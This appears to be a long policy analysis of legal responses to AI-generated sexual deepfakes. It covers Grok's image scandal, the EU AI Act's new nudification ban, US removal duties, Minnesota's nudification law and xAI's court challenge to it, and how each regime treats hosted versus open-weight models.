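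xAI has also taken the opposite position in court. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM, its first case against a user, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. By November there were at least three such suits, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). They support the view that the person who makes an abusive image is the wrongdoer, and they may deter others. But a handful of suits is very small next to some three million images. The existence of a guilty user also does not show that the company took reasonable care.

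### What regulators said about video

Grok makes video as well as still images, and SpaceXSI refers to a single "image- and video-generation tool". Vergnolle links xAI's attitude to safety with its launch of the "spicy mode" for video. But none of the four counts covers video, and the European and Irish announcements mention only images.

In the UK, the ICO's investigations cover Grok's potential to produce "harmful sexualised image and video content". Ofcom applies the same limits to images and video. In general, an image or video that a chatbot makes without searching the internet falls under the Online Safety Act only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with others on the service. If it is pornographic, the operator must check users' ages, which does not protect an adult depicted without consent. Making the video generator more realistic would therefore not bring the standalone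 service under the illegal content duties that Ofcom enforces.

### What produced the changes

X introduced the main restrictions before any European regulator had reached a finding. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and the ICO had contacted both companies by 7 January. X put image creation behind a paywall on 8 January, and Ofcom opened its formal case on 12 January. The stricter block followed on 14 January, before the European Commission's announcement on 26 January. Rankin describes the paywall as a response to national bans and the investigations governments were announcing. Governments were also threatening to suspend X and Grok, and victims and the press were protesting, so the restrictions can't be attributed to any single rule.

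Blocking access is the response most likely to have had a quick effect. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) records that some bans ended after the company introduced safety measures. A ban threatens revenue immediately, and a government can impose one without establishing which company designed the faulty safeguard. But it also cuts off lawful users. Ofcom warned that blocking X could seriously affect free expression and that UK law sets a high bar for doing so.

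The formal cases have been much slower. Eleven months after the images appeared, the European Commission had not decided its case, and Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding by its October update. In its published case, Ofcom attributes only one change to its intervention, the age-check repair, which had little to do with Grok. Fair procedure takes time, and Ofcom had said in February that such cases typically last months. But a company has little reason to delay a launch if the decision will come a year later.

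Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed its new ban on nudification systems when it had yet to enforce the DSA against X. Her case is strongest for images posted on X, where existing duties applied, and weaker for a private generator. The UK's experience suggests that rules written for platforms can miss images that never appear on one, although data protection law may fill part of that gap.

### If Grok's image model had been open-weight

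The paywall and the filter worked because every request passed through the company's servers. If xAI had published the weights, X could still have switched off Grok's public account. That would probably have ended most of the flood, since its size depended on a free tool inside a very large social platform. But anyone with a copy of the model could have kept using it elsewhere without either restriction.

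Abuse of open models is slower and harder to see. At the rate Oh measured, Grok's account needed less than four hours to produce as many images as the 41 days of synthetic images and videos that Cui and colleagues collected from the forum they studied, although Grok's were generally milder. Oh and CCDH could measure the scale because the account posted its images publicly, which isn't the case for images made and kept on private computers.

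If xAI had released its model for download, the platform cases against X would have changed least, because they concern what X allowed people to post. The ICO could still have examined how xAI developed the model, but it could not have made xAI correct the copies that people had downloaded. Virginia's argument about missing safeguards would have been harder to win if the images had come from versions that other people had altered. xAI would also have had no account records to help it identify the users it sued.

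## The European Union's ban on nudification systems

Most of the EU rules that authorities applied to Grok concern what a platform shows or how a company handles personal data. In July 2026 the EU legislated against the generating tool itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds two prohibitions to the AI Act's list of banned practices in Article 5. They took effect on 2 December 2026. Because they apply to the AI system, they can reach videos that users generate in private and never post, which platform rules such as the UK's largely do not cover.

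### What the prohibitions cover

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that produces or alters realistic images, video or audio of a real, identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. The consent must be explicit, informed and freely given, and it must cover the generation itself, so agreeing to pose for a photograph does not count as consent to a nudified version of it.

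Point (bb) does the same for CSAM, using definitions from a 2011 directive on the sexual abuse of children. It applies regardless of consent and covers wholly synthetic material. The exception is for people who can rely on a "without right" defence in national law, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies.

The limits of point (ba) appear mostly in recital 12, part of the law's explanatory preamble, which guides courts but creates no duties. The recital defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban applies only if the person looks or sounds believable, even if the scene does not. It does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. Medical images and virtual fitting rooms are also excluded if no intimate parts show or the person has consented. Article 5(1b)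 excludes edits to an existing intimate picture, such as brightening it, that do not expose more or change the sexual act.

Point (ba) therefore does not ban a realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini unless it exposes one of the listed parts. Much of what Grok's public account posted would fall outside the ban for this reason, but the ban would cover the more explicit material from Grok's app and website.

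### Purpose, safeguards and use

Article 5(1a) sets out when a provider breaks either prohibition. Under what can be called the purpose condition, a provider may not offer a system intended to generate the prohibited material. The safeguards condition covers systems with other purposes, and a breach requires all of the following:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
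- Users can obtain that result without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A single freak result would not be enough, because it is not reproducible. The safeguards condition is similar in this respect to the design defect test that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose for US courts.

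Deployers have a narrower duty and break the prohibition only if they use a system *for the purpose* of generating the material. An advertising agency does not breach Article 5 if it makes ordinary commercials with a badly filtered video generator, or if its generator produces a nude image by accident. A studio does breach it if it gets round the filters of a lawful system to make an intimate video of an actress without her consent.

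### Which safeguards count

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards at both the model and application layers. Data cleaning and refusal training happen while the developer is building the model. Safe prompt design, checks on requests and results, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a procedure for acting on complaints are mostly the job of whoever runs the service. None of these is compulsory. The ban makes the provider of the finished system responsible for the result, whichever layer the safeguards are in. An app operator that builds on someone else's model cannot clean the training data, so it would have to compensate with filters.

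The recital treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them that need no significant technical modification. A provider must therefore expect users to reword a refused prompt, but probably need not expect them to retrain the model.

"Sufficiently reduce" is a softer test than the article's requirement to "reliably prevent". In an invented example, a hosted service receives 100,000 abusive requests a month, blocks 99.5 per cent of them and still delivers 500 prohibited clips. The provider can argue that no competitor does better, but a victim can reply that 500 clips a month is not reliable prevention, particularly if the same trick works every time. For open-weight systems the two tests may give opposite results. If filtering data protects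 a released model as little as Creţu and colleagues found, a developer could match the state of the art and still prevent almost nothing.

Recital 12 also considers how a provider releases its system. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse within the limits of privacy law. When users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and its distribution strategy, "such as open-source releases". An open-source provider that cannot recall its files might only have to publish a corrected version. This is realistic, but it means that releasing a system openly reduces what its provider must do afterwards.

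### Five parties under the rule

**A nudifier site built on an open-weight model.** This is the clearest of the five cases. The operator offers an AI system under its own name, so it is the provider, whoever trained the model. Its likely defence is consent. Under the Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A site might therefore tell customers to upload only pictures of consenting people, and claim that non-consensual images are not its purpose. Under Recital 12, however, systems intended for intimate material are expected to have means of reliably collecting and demonstrating consent. Even if a court accepted the stated purpose, the site would probably fail the safeguards condition, since abuse is easy to foresee and repeat.

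A general video service with filters has a lawful purpose, so whether the ban covers it depends on its safeguards. A company is probably outside the ban if it checks uploaded photographs, prompts and finished clips, tests its filters, and repairs the failures that people report, but probably not if it launches first and adds filters after a scandal. Nobody yet knows what failure rate a regulator would accept, or how fast a provider must correct a fault.

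Because Article 5 covers only AI *systems*, the ban, read literally, does not cover a developer that publishes only a model's weights, however carelessly it filtered its training data. Yet the legislators listed training and architecture among the features that can make abuse foreseeable, and the recital mentions data cleaning and open-source releases. These references also make sense for a complete system published openly, so they do not settle whether the ban covers weights alone. Developers often add software for running the model or an online demonstration, and the more complete the package, the easier it is to classify as a system.

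If a regulator did treat such a release as a system, the safeguards condition would apply to the developer. The unaltered Wan2.2 model could depict nudity in tests, which suggests that its users need no significant technical modification. For a model that cannot do this, the dispute would be over whether fine-tuning counts as such a modification, since it is quick and cheap but changes the weights. Developers of older models could also argue that the ban does not cover them, because placing on the market means *first* making something available there, and they did so before the ban. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, its press release on the final vote, implies that existing systems are covered, since it gives companies until 2 December to bring their systems into line. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests that they do not think it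 clearly does.

A person who fine-tunes a video model on pornography and uploads the new weights has a more obvious purpose than the original developer, but may also fall outside the ban, because the upload is a model rather than a system. If the same person adds an interface, the purpose condition can apply, even to a hobbyist who charges nothing. The image-editing tools that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face had interfaces, so the people who built them would be the first to examine. The sharing site is harder to reach, because Article 5 lists placing on the market, putting into service and use, but not passing on what others have already released.

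The Act's rules on general-purpose models probably do not fill this gap. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that someone who modifies a model may become its provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than that.

The ban on use does not cover a man who downloads a model and makes an intimate video of a colleague for himself, because he acts in a personal capacity and is therefore not a deployer. If he used a nudifier site instead, the site would be in breach but he would not. He may well be committing a crime, since the regulation leaves criminal law in place, including national laws under a 2024 directive on violence against women. The regulation also preserves the colleague's right to sue over her image, privacy and dignity.

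A lawyer could, however, argue that a man who assembles a working generator at home is its provider, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. But a provider acts under its own name or trademark, which hardly describes someone working in secret. A person who regularly earns money by making such videos for others would probably count as a deployer, as under the European Commission's transparency guidelines.

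### How the text was negotiated

The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, meant to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, contained neither prohibition. In early 2026, MEPs disagreed about adding a ban even as anger over Grok grew, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits a coalition of 57 MEPs with getting the ban into the text, while Greens/EFA's *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* (2026) credits that group's initiative.

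Spain proposed a ban, and the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records how other national governments responded. Belgium agreed with the aim but did not want it to hold up the Omnibus. Ireland supported a ban if it was carefully drafted, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed adding any new prohibitions, because the resulting delay would leave companies less time to prepare for rules due in August.

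The Council, which represents national governments, adopted a position containing both bans on 13 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament adopted its own position later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that both texts were meant to confine the ban to systems without adequate safeguards, but only the Council's covered child abuse material. The final text also covers it.

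AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin human rights organisation that studies automated decisions, supported the ban while the two texts were still under discussion. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) set out the organisation's conditions. They argued that no provider can guarantee that its safeguards won't be bypassed, so liability should fall on those who fail to take reasonable precautions. The final text contains provisions corresponding to several of their demands.

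| AlgorithmWatch's demand | Final text |
|---|---|
| Define consent precisely | Largely met in point (ba) |
| Leave out people who do not exist | Met for adults; synthetic CSAM is covered |
| Ban only systems without adequate safeguards | Met, except for systems intended for abuse |
| Hold whoever strips out safeguards liable, not the original provider | Partly met; there is no express rule, but significant technical modification counts in the original provider's favour |
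| Protect careful open-source providers | Partly met, through recital 12 |
| Require apps that edit pictures of real people to obtain consent | Met only for systems intended for intimate material |
| Disclose which model an app uses | Not part of the ban |

Disclosure would have helped to fill the gap that Ding and colleagues noted in research linking nudifiers to particular models.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, was more critical. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with AlgorithmWatch and others, it urged MEPs to reject the whole package after negotiators agreed on it on 7 May. It objected partly to the procedure, because Article 112 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission propose new prohibitions every year, after proper assessment and consultation. EDRi thought that legislators had rushed the new prohibitions into a bill about simplification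 and used them to make a deregulatory package look protective. The MEP Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people had seen a gap in the law and the Omnibus as an opportunity to close it. Acting quickly had a real advantage, since the ban applied within a year of the Grok images, but the haste may help to explain why the legal position of bare models remains so unclear.

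EDRi also warned that vague ideas of intimacy could lead companies to filter too much, which would harm sex workers, sexual health information and lawful adult expression. The list of body parts in recital 12 and the exclusions for consenting people reduce this risk but do not remove it, because a general video service that fears a large fine may find it easier to refuse all nudity than to verify consent. EDRi's argument that the real issue for adults is consent rather than body parts is persuasive in one respect, because the ban may not help a woman whom Grok put in a transparent-looking bikini without her consent.

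The paper also called for protecting security testing. Recital 13 protects tests for CSAM where national law allows them, but recital 12 has no similar passage for tests involving adults. A researcher who uploads a real woman's photograph to see whether a nudifier will undress her may need her explicit consent.

Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Magenta, 2026, *European Parliament gives the green light to a ban on "nudifier" apps*). The vote also covered the delay to rules on high-risk AI, so the abstentions are a poor measure of support for the ban. The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

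### Who enforces the ban

The regulation divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Office supervises deployers within the same group, and national authorities supervise other deployers. Some systems under specialist supervision are exceptions.

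The AI Office would supervise Grok on both grounds, because one group owns the model, the chatbot and X. For a system embedded in a large platform, the AI Office is to start from the platform's risk assessments under the DSA, although it can also investigate independently. X never mentioned Grok in its reports, which makes them an awkward starting point. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office has four months to state whether it will.

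National authorities are responsible for nudifiers that run on another company's open-weight model and for small video services built on someone else's model. These regulators, whose readiness varies, therefore oversee most services that exist for abuse. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in the week before the ban, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. People can complain to an authority or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, and the AI Office has an online complaint tool for systems within its remit.

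The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to most companies, but the lower applies to small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An operator with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000. A profitable operator may accept that cost, so an order withdrawing the system from the market could matter more, provided the operator obeys it.

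The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the two prohibitions to complement its non-binding general guidance on Article 5, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Until that court rules, a developer of open weights cannot be certain how the prohibitions apply to it.

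### The first day

On the morning of 2 December, the news site Indicator found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible from Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that the ten websites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Many could turn a photograph into an explicit video of a sexual act chosen from a menu.

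The sites' main concession to the law seemed to be a checkbox or warning asking customers to confirm that they had consent. The customer's confirmation includes no evidence from the person in the photograph, so it seems unlikely to meet the standard in recital 12.

The reporters then tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None refused it because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure and six displayed a nude result, all without payment. This test does not prove a breach, because the person did not exist and the ban protects identifiable people. A site might have treated a real photograph differently, though nothing suggests that any did. Mantzarlis argues that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal safe harbour for tests with pictures donated for the purpose.

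Nine sites were reachable on the first morning of the ban, but that is little evidence of how enforcement will go. Australia's regulator needed months to get the most-used nudifiers to withdraw or comply. The audit does show that the leading sites did not leave just because the ban took effect, even though the regulation had given them more than four months' notice.

At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. If the label is accurate, the site operators are providers of prohibited systems and a national authority must pursue them, while Alibaba's responsibility depends on whether the weights it released count as a system.

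The European Commission sent its questions to Apple, Google and Meta on the same day, but under the DSA. It asked about Google Search as well as the two app stores, including how the companies had assessed the risk of spreading nudifiers and how they kept minors from downloading illegal apps. Article 5 does not oblige an app store or search engine to remove someone else's system, so the Commission needed another law to put pressure on them. The services in the audit were websites, which do not need an app store, so the questions to Google about Search and to Meta matter more for them. The reporters found that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites.

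## United States: removal duties, state laws on tools, and federal pre-emption

Unlike the EU's new ban, the federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, deals with intimate images after someone has published them. A few states have since tried to regulate the tools that make the images, while the White House has pressed for limits on state AI laws.

### The Take It Down Act

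The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image or video of an identifiable person online without that person's consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers AI-made "digital forgeries" as well as real recordings. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence for publication is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

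The Act also imposes a removal duty on platforms, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing on 19 May 2026. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and any duplicates within 48 hours or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. Victims can complain to the FTC but cannot sue the platform under the Act.

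According to the National Law Review, the removal duty applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for user content or regularly publish, curate, host or make available non-consensual intimate images. A company that only trains a video model does neither. It is unclear whether the duty covers a hosted generator that returns each clip privately to the customer. A person who makes a clip and keeps it has not published it.

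A right to removal within 48 hours helps only someone who can tell a platform what to remove. In February 2026, three women testified to Minnesota legislators that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and of dozens of others. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts that he had taken one woman's family photograph from her private Facebook account. She does not know where the images are now.

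In May the FTC tried to bring nudifiers under the Act by sending warning letters to 12 of the companies that run them. It told the companies that they appeared to be in violation because victims had no way to request removal of images on their platforms, but it did not allege that the tools themselves were unlawful. A company could resolve this complaint by adding a request form and acting on requests, while still generating nude images of people for its customers. The letters show how far the FTC is willing to stretch the definition of a platform, but the removal duty still begins only after an image exists.

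The letters threatened penalties without imposing any. The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no procedure for receiving them, and said in guidance to businesses that it was investigating violations. In September it was still explaining to victims how to report a platform that missed the deadline. Platforms may have become faster at removing images without any formal case, but complaints alone cannot show whether they have. The short deadline and the Act's protection for good-faith removals also give platforms a reason to remove lawful material when in doubt.

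### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed without opposition in January 2026 during the outcry over Grok, would give victims a federal civil claim against people who knowingly disclose a sexual deepfake, ask for one, or make or possess one intending to disclose it. The defendant must have known that the person depicted did not consent, or recklessly disregarded the possibility. A court could award $150,000 without proof of financial loss, and up to $250,000 where the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

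The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where a companion version was pending when the Senate voted. The Senate passed an earlier version in 2024, but the House never took it up. The current bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

Even if it passes, it would mainly target individuals, so it has the weakness that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues see in user liability generally. According to testimony to the Minnesota legislature, more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The claim would be most useful to women like the three witnesses, who did know.

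### Three attempts to reach the tools

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes states moving from punishing people who make or share deepfakes to restricting the services that make them possible. It mentions Texas and California alongside Minnesota. The three measures below use different legal tests.

| | Minnesota's nudification law | California's AB 621 | San Francisco's lawsuit |
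|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Whoever owns or controls a service that lets users nudify | Operators of deepfake pornography services, and others who help them | Operators of 16 nudifier websites |
| Mental element | None in the text | Knowledge, for those who help | None in the unfair competition law, though some laws it relies on have one |
| Penalty | Up to $500,000 per access, download or use; victims can also sue | Up to $250,000 in damages for malicious conduct; public prosecutors can also sue | Civil penalties and court orders to stop |
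| Status | In force 1 August 2026; on hold since 2 October | In force since January 2026 | Filed August 2024; one settlement by mid-2025 |
| Result | Two months of possible enforcement | Hard to observe | Ten sites closed or blocked in California by mid-2025 |

San Francisco sued nudifier websites under an unfair competition law that predates generative AI. The city attorney, David Chiu, argued that the sites were competing unfairly by breaking state and federal laws on intimate images and child abuse material. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. One operator, Briver, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. That is a small sum for such a trade, so the closures probably mattered more than the payment. But they took most of a year, and Mantzarlis found nudifiers in wide use more than two years after the suit began.

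**California's AB 621** extends liability to a nudifier's suppliers. A firm that provides a service on which a deepfake pornography business depends, such as hosting or payment processing, can be liable if it knowingly helps. The law presumes that a supplier is in breach if it is still serving the business 30 days after receiving evidence of what the business does. This avoids much of the difficulty of a knowledge requirement, because a victim or prosecutor can give the supplier that knowledge by sending a notice. It also partly addresses the concern that payment firms will be too cautious, since a firm that has received no notice has less reason to drop a lawful adult business. The law's success will be hard to measure, however, because there is no court record when a host drops a nudifier before the 30 days are up.

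Minnesota's law is the most far-reaching. FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill* reports that an earlier bill failed in the previous session, but in 2026 the legislature passed a new one with a single vote against. The text published by the Minnesota Legislature forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, application, software or other service from letting a user nudify an image or video with it. To nudify means to alter or generate an image or video so that it shows an intimate part absent from the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would think it belonged to the individual depicted. The law also forbids advertising such a service.

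Minnesota's law favours victims more than the EU ban does. It has no exception for consent, so the consent checkbox that many nudifiers rely on does not protect a website. It also protects more of the body, because its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the breast. The state argues that the law applies when a tool puts a fully clothed person into a Speedo. The law could therefore cover many of the Grok bikini pictures that the EU ban does not.

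Minnesota's text is also much harsher on operators than the EU's rules. The EU excuses a general service that has reasonable and adequate safeguards, but Minnesota's text does not mention safeguards. The hosted service imagined earlier, whose filters miss 500 clips a month, could in theory owe up to $250 million for each month's failures. A court would be unlikely to impose that much. It might also decide that a company that filters requests does not "allow" the uses its filters miss, a question the text does not settle.

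Whether the law covers developers of open-weight models depends largely on an exemption. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the state's House of Representatives, explains that the law does not apply where the tool requires substantial technological or artistic skill from a person who directs and controls the output. This protects conventional editing software. It is less clear whether it protects downloadable weights. Installing a model takes some skill, but the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, and a user may need very little of that once the model is running. Since the law expressly covers software downloads, the state could try to apply it to a developer or a sharing site that the EU ban probably misses. The developer could reply that the weights alone do not nudify images, or that the user supplied the skill.

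The definition also compares the result with an "original" image or video. That comparison fits a clip made from a photograph, but it works less well for one made only from a typed celebrity name, because there may be no original.

### The case against Minnesota's law

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) recounts that the federal district court refused an emergency order on 31 July and a longer-lasting one on 4 September. Judge Donovan Frank held that a company fearing irreparable harm would have sued sooner than almost three months after the governor signed the bill. He also found that the public interest was steeply in the state's favour. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to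 win on the constitutional question.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put Minnesota's nudification ban on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order is one sentence long and gives no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). A court can grant this kind of relief without deciding the case, so the order is not necessarily a verdict on the law.

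In February, the same court had left Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes in force because a state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The judges may have found xAI's three-month delay more acceptable, or they may have seen more merit in the company's argument.

The scope of the order is also uncertain. Press reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked the district court to bar enforcement against itself, and the only defendant is the attorney general. A victim suing another nudifier under the law might argue that the order does not affect her.

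The first constitutional question is whether the law regulates speech at all. The First Amendment protects pictures as well as words. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, so the state must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny and survives if it serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

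Minnesota argues that it is regulating a function of a tool. The Attorney General's brief compares nudifying software with code for printing guns and devices for breaking digital locks, which courts have treated as functional. The state argues that xAI expresses nothing by offering Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, even if users express something with it. It adds that xAI cannot rely on its users' rights, because the company forbids nudification, bans people who attempt it and has sued some of them.

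This argument is respectable, but the law's own test makes it harder to sustain, because nobody can tell whether a tool has broken the law without checking what the picture shows. The state replies that courts sometimes treat a rule as neutral even when officials must read the speech to apply it, and that the law targets harm to people, whatever idea the picture expresses.

If a court does treat the law as a restriction on speech, its breadth becomes the main issue. xAI's objections, and the state's replies, include these:

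- *Bare skin that people routinely show in public.* The definition covers a shirtless man or a swimmer. The state answers that the wrong lies in exposing parts of the body that the person had covered in that particular image.
- *Satire.* xAI gives the example of a male politician drawn as a shirtless strongman. The state replies that a realistic-looking fake is not parody, and that an artist can still make the picture by hand in an editing program.
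- *Consenting adults.* The Free Speech Center records xAI's complaint that the law bans images even when the person depicted agreed to them or made them. The state's answer is that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photograph.
- *Liability without fault.* A company can be liable although its terms prohibit nudification and it enforces them. The state points to xAI's own figures for 2026, which include 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, as proof that the company can identify abuse.

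The answer on consent is the weakest of these. A film studio may want to generate a nude scene that an actress has approved so that she does not have to perform it, and filming the scene would defeat that purpose. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, accepts that the apps are harmful and that people should shun those who use them. But in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), he calls the law ridiculously overbroad and argues that it lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech. A consent exception and a safeguards test like the EU's would remove much of xAI's case, but they would also bring the disputes over evidence that Minnesota's simpler rule avoids.

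The state's argument about less restrictive alternatives is stronger. xAI says that existing laws, including the Take It Down Act, would restrict less speech. Minnesota replies that these laws work only after someone has found the image. It also argues that the tool harms a person's dignity by making the image, whether or not anyone else sees it. Because xAI challenges the law as a whole, it must show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The state notes that the company gave figures for abuse but none for the lawful images that the law would block.

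xAI's technical capabilities may matter as much as legal doctrine. The company conceded that it could switch off the relevant feature selectively. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), it told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota. A company that hosts its model can obey one state's law without withdrawing from the rest of the country. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this with copies that people already have.

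### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It overrides conflicting state law and is the reason victims can rarely sue a social platform over a user's post. Minnesota's law states that it leaves this protection intact.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model generated the picture. The protection does not cover information that the service is responsible for creating "in whole or in part". A video generator seems to create its output, since it produces every frame from the user's photograph and sentence, whereas a social platform only stores the user's clip. Many lawyers therefore expect the defence to fail. The company would reply that it supplied a neutral tool, like a word processor, and the user decided what to make. This argument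 is stronger for a tool that follows a harmless general instruction than for a website that offers a menu of sexual acts, because the website's operator has also chosen the content.

Minnesota's free-speech argument is in tension with this. To show that xAI has no speech of its own, the state says that Grok Imagine only helps users generate content. It quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 appeals court decision that tools for communicating other people's content are not content themselves. The court used that point to hold a website immune under Section 230. A victim suing the company behind a generator would want to argue that the company made the image. Courts could reconcile these positions by treating the tool's design as a product, so that liability arises from what the company built and nobody needs to call it a publisher. The Florida court that let a product claim against Character.AI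 proceed took roughly this approach. AI Challenge Watch lists only free-speech theories in xAI's complaint, so this case may not settle the Section 230 question.

Intermediaries have a better claim to Section 230's protection. A sharing site that hosts a stranger's fine-tuned model, or a platform that carries a nudifier's advertisement, is much closer to the kind of firm Congress meant to protect in 1996. A state suing such a firm would have to base its case on the firm's own conduct, such as continuing to process payments after a notice. AB 621's focus on knowing help fits such a case better than Minnesota's rule does.

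### Defendants abroad

Minnesota's law gives its courts jurisdiction whenever the victim lives in the state, but a judgment against an anonymous operator in another country is hard to collect. San Francisco's results suggest that some sites will close or block a state anyway, as eSafety found in Australia. If a site does neither, American authorities can seize its domain name if it is registered in the United States, as the Manhattan District Attorney's office did in 2026, or pursue the suppliers that AB621 covers.

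xAI, which challenged Minnesota's ban, is a large American company with a general-purpose generator, assets at risk and the lawyers to fight the case. An offshore nudifier has little reason to appear in court at all. This distorts how these laws develop, because judges will rule on the hardest application first. A ruling for xAI might also lift the ban on services that exist only for abuse.

### Federal pre-emption

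Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. It also put some federal broadband funding at risk for states with such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its direct effect depends on lawsuits and federal funding.

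The order also called for officials to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. The White House's recommendations, published in March 2026, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models and from penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model. States would keep their general laws against fraud and child abuse, including bans on CSAM made with AI.

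Whether Minnesota's law would survive such a statute depends on how Congress worded it. The child-safety exception might save the law where the victim is a child, but the law protects adults through the same sentence, and most victims of nudifiers are women. The state could argue that the law penalises a company for its own act of offering a service. xAI could reply that no violation occurs until a user asks for an unlawful image, so the penalty is for the user's conduct. The state has the better argument against a nudifier built on someone else's model, since the operator did not develop the model and sells the abuse as its product. The recommendation would probably end any prospect of state liability for developers of open weights, and no federal liability would replace it, because the Take It Down Act does not cover developers.

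AB 621 looks safer from federal pre-emption because a payment firm or web host is not an AI developer, and the law punishes its decision to keep helping.

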